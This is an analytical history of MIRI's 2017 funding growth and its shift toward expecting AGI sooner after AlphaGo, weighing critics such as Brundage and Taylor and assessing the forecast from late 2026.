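Part of the 2017 increase came from Open Philanthropy, which renewed its support earlier than planned, with $3.75 million over three years, and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement.

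It was still sceptical of the research, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it was now more convinced that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. This claim is much weaker than saying the research was probably useful, and it depended heavily on a single reviewer.

The change was still enough for Lewis to lose a $1,000 bet with the researcher Carl Shulman, which he had mentioned in the October exchange. They had bet at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis conceded, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis said that losing suggested MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. *Bet Payoff 1* describes a separate bet that Lewis also lost, after only four months. He had bet that within two years Open Philanthropy would report neither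 more confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant.

Open Philanthropy continued its support with $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

A cryptocurrency boom brought MIRI even more money in 2017. Cryptocurrency donations made up about 42% of the year's total, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Without the cryptocurrency donations, MIRI still raised about $3.4 million, roughly one and a half times its entire 2016 income.

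In 2016 MIRI had imagined holding future fundraisers in September, but it held the next one in December and raised double its highest target. It now planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and to keep 18 months of reserves instead of 12. It dropped its earlier plan to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers. MIRI still wanted donations, but told its long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects.

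## When and why did MIRI come to expect AGI sooner?

MIRI announced its change of view on 30 April 2017, but in January 2016 Yudkowsky had already taken a result in the board game Go as a sign that AGI might be close.

### AlphaGo

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Go is very hard for the search methods that had worked in chess, and human masters rely heavily on intuition. DeepMind trained a neural network to suggest moves without looking ahead, and according to Quanta Magazine (2016), this network alone played about as well as a human amateur. DeepMind then had the network play against itself to estimate how likely a position was to lead to a win. AlphaGo combined these estimates with a search through possible lines of play that concentrated on the moves the network suggested.

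In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. On 27 January Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or self-driving cars. A learning program had matched human intuition at Go, which suggested to him that human intelligence was less complicated than people supposed and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations. He did not think that deep learning would necessarily lead to AGI. He thought the next sign might be a similar jump in AI's ability to write programs.

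In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in Seoul. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the result a rout. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) tried to explain why professional commentators had thought the early games were close. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it had no reason to build a visible lead. Lee might have been losing steadily while the board looked even, and moves that looked like mistakes might have been too good for people to understand.

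Yudkowsky wrote this after the second game and posted it during the third. AlphaGo then lost the fourth after some strange play, and he added a note saying that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the piece. He wrote that the even-looking positions might only be a quirk of AlphaGo's search method. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that machines might remain partly superhuman but beatable for longer than he had assumed.

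The loss was less of a problem for what he had written about the pace of progress. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan to beating Lee in about five months, which he saw as a small example of how AI might advance in jumps. He also stressed that one company with a big insight had overtaken everyone else without relying on the detailed work that had gone into earlier Go programs.

### Autumn 2016

MIRI's fundraising material that autumn, with Soares's range of 15 to 150 years, showed no such urgency. Open Philanthropy thought there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the October question session, someone asked whether MIRI shared this view. Taylor replied that she did, speaking for herself and not for MIRI. Her answer is compatible with Soares's range. Open Philanthropy's estimate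 was bolder then than it sounds now, and it had used about 8,500 words to defend it.

Taylor also told MIRI's questioner how she would judge whether transformative AI was near. She would ask how well current algorithms performed on tasks that needed various capabilities, how much of that performance depended on programmers adjusting the system to the task, and how much it would improve with better hardware. She would also ask whether many credible researchers thought transformative AI was close.

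On 14 September, two days before the fundraiser opened, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind". People at MIRI seem to have changed their views at different speeds, and the organisation said nothing until enough of its senior staff agreed.

### What MIRI claimed in April 2017

MIRI gave four lines of evidence for shorter timelines and called the list far from exhaustive:

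- AI research was becoming visibly more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it.
- Researchers were taking the idea of AGI more seriously, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had shown that it was easier to outperform the best humans in areas like Go than people might have expected.

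The first three are about the effort going into AI. More money and talent should make AGI arrive sooner on almost any view of how hard it is to build. But the three overlap, because profits attract funding and funding attracts researchers, so they are weaker evidence than three independent developments would be. Only AlphaGo bears directly on how much remains to be discovered.

On average, MIRI's research staff assigned a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had "a year or two ago". They had no consensus on timelines, and their combined estimate was still a "medium-to-high probability" that AGI would not be developed by 2035.

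MIRI published no figures, so a rise from 20% to 30% or from 30% to 45% would fit this description. The starting point is also vague, since "a year or two ago" could mean before the Fan Hui result or after the Lee Sedol match.

### From Go to other abilities

AlphaGo led MIRI to lower its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed. Professional Go is very hard for people and depends heavily on recognising patterns, so one might have expected AI researchers to need an important new idea to master it. DeepMind did it with fairly general algorithms and a great deal of computing power, and within months AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. Existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up. MIRI reasoned that other human abilities might also take fewer new ideas than expected.

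In a footnote, MIRI denied that AlphaGo was important because of any large conceptual advance. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's emphasis in March 2016 on DeepMind's big insight. If AlphaGo depended on a rare insight, its success is weak evidence of how far existing methods can go. Both readings can support shorter timelines, Yudkowsky's because it makes sudden jumps more likely and MIRI's because it means fewer jumps are needed.

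The argument also depends on AlphaGo's success having been surprising. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, had estimated in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the recent rate. Just before the Lee match, users of the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, had given it only about 20%, and that he had not disagreed. When a reader pointed out the sites' figures, he answered that they covered all users, not just superforecasters. Either way, the larger surprise was probably the January news about Fan Hui.

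Miles Brundage, who studied progress in AI, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that even that news was less surprising in context. He wrote in February, before AlphaGo played Lee, that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much the algorithms had improved.

AlphaGo played much better with more hardware. Its smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. It had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of about 2,200. The largest version, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3,000. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, and one with an 800-point lead wins about 99 in 100.

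DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games and put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. Programs using deep learning were already improving fast before AlphaGo appeared. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go to predict superhuman play within four years. Brundage counted that prediction as only one year off, and concluded that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo's victory.

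This weakens the case that AlphaGo was a sudden break, but it helps MIRI's narrower claim. If hardware could raise the same basic method from amateur to professional strength, existing techniques scaled well. Brundage drew that lesson himself, and added that human level was not a natural stopping point for AI.

Later results removed one of his reservations, that nobody yet knew whether AlphaGo could learn without human games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and that by October a version trained only by playing itself had surpassed it.

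The step from Go to other abilities is the weakest part of the argument. Go's rules are fixed and fully known, so a program can play endless practice games and always find out who won. Few human tasks are like that, and Yudkowsky himself had called Go much less rich than the real world. Brundage thought AI researchers had mostly demonstrated general methods for building narrow systems, which need not bring general systems much closer. AlphaGo was good evidence that AI would master narrow skills faster than expected, but weaker evidence that AGI would arrive sooner.

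### What MIRI did about it

MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would enter the field before then, so the existing laboratories would have more influence and MIRI's relationships with them would matter more. It also concluded that it should favour research that could produce results before AGI arrived, and take more seriously the possibility that AGI would resemble current machine learning. MIRI had already been moving in both directions, and its machine learning agenda had started from the premise that AGI would arrive in about 20 years, but it would now move faster.

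As a result, MIRI narrowed its outreach and concentrated on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It also had a joint research project with DeepMind. Soares handed much of his management work to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, and general communications to Bensinger, so he could spend more time on research.

MIRI also began exploring new research directions, and decided to keep this work private until at least late 2017. It was unsure whether the results would help people build AGI as well as align it. If they did, publishing them might shorten timelines slightly and leave less time for safety research. Keeping the work private also meant researchers didn't have to weigh that risk for every new result.

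In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said the part of this work that had most excited him was an attempt to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align. These would not rely on gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning that improves a system through many small adjustments. MIRI had just become more confident that AGI would resemble machine learning, but its pessimism about aligning such systems probably helps explain why it looked elsewhere. If AGI was likely to come sooner and by a dangerous route, MIRI had more reason to look for an alternative but less time to find one.

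Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI's implementation was to blame. MIRI was looking for other plans while continuing its agent foundations work. Because most of the research was private, outsiders had little chance to find its mistakes or build on it.

By early 2024 MIRI, with Bourgon as chief executive, had put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. One colleague dissented, arguing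 that research was still what MIRI did best.

Timelines also contributed to this change. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances. This was the AlphaGo argument again, but based on systems with much broader abilities. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation was AGI in nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

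### Taylor's objection

Taylor became a critic of short timelines after leaving MIRI. *The AI Timelines Scam* (Taylor, 2019) described an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers had called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

Taylor argued that funding incentives push forecasts toward earlier dates, because a project looks more valuable if success is near. She gave the example of the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union after its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. Fear of rivals has a similar effect. In the 1980s, some American computer scientists apparently exaggerated the threat from a Japanese AI programme to win government funding. Secrecy makes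 such claims harder to check, and Taylor said a respected person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all. She thought most people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and she did not rule out AGI within 20 years.

She did not name the organisation. One commenter guessed it was MIRI, which did keep research private for the reason she described. But the claim she criticised is stronger than the one MIRI made in April 2017, when it gave its main reasons openly and thought it fairly likely that there would be no AGI by 2035.

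The blogger Scott Alexander replied that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Another commenter pointed out that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had said AGI was far off. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to avoid hype, for fear of another. Taylor accepted that mainstream opinion could distort forecasts too, but thought the pressure towards short timelines was having large effects.

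On secrecy, one participant compared AGI with nuclear weapons, where open discussion of whether a bomb was possible would have done real harm. Another suggested, as a compromise, that an organisation could publish its probabilities and say roughly how much they depended on reasons it would not share. MIRI did only part of this in 2017, giving reasons but no numbers.

Taylor's argument is a good reason to distrust unsupported claims from an organisation that needs funding, but it is weaker against MIRI's first three lines of evidence. Excitement and investment may bias what people say about AGI, but they also fund research that brings it closer, and MIRI was relying on their effect on research. Six years later, a commenter who had expected the hype to collapse wrote that, whatever their motives, those promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction.

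### The 2017 statement in late 2026

That verdict also fits MIRI's statement. Its staff raised their probability of AGI before 2035, and progress in the nine years since is reason to raise it further. Much of that progress came from training larger models on more data with more computing power, as the AlphaGo argument implied. But new ideas mattered too. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, two months after MIRI's post. Language models also acquired their general abilities mainly by learning from human writing, which there was little reason to expect from AlphaGo.

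Yudkowsky suggested that the next sign would be a jump in programming ability, and this has partly happened. Language models now write programs that would have seemed far out of reach in 2016, though it is less clear that they improved in one jump. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, describes progress as gradual but relentless.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed less steadily than the technology itself. Expected timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, but many people became more sceptical during 2025. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Because forecasts have swung this much, the latest ones are a poor standard for judging one from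 2017.

MIRI's 2017 statement is hard to compare with later ones because it gave neither a median date nor a probability. Even precise forecasts are easy to misread. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected several newspapers that had attributed one forecaster's estimate to a colleague. Yudkowsky remains reluctant to offer dates. He has summed up his reply to a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

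Nobody can yet say whether MIRI's change in 2017 was the right size. The year 2035 is eight years away, and AGI before then would not by itself prove the estimate wrong, since a combined probability of, say, 65% for no AGI by 2035 leaves a 35% chance of AGI by then. But by 2023, before much of the recent progress, its researchers' expectations had moved to around 2032, so if the 2017 change was wrong, it was probably too small.
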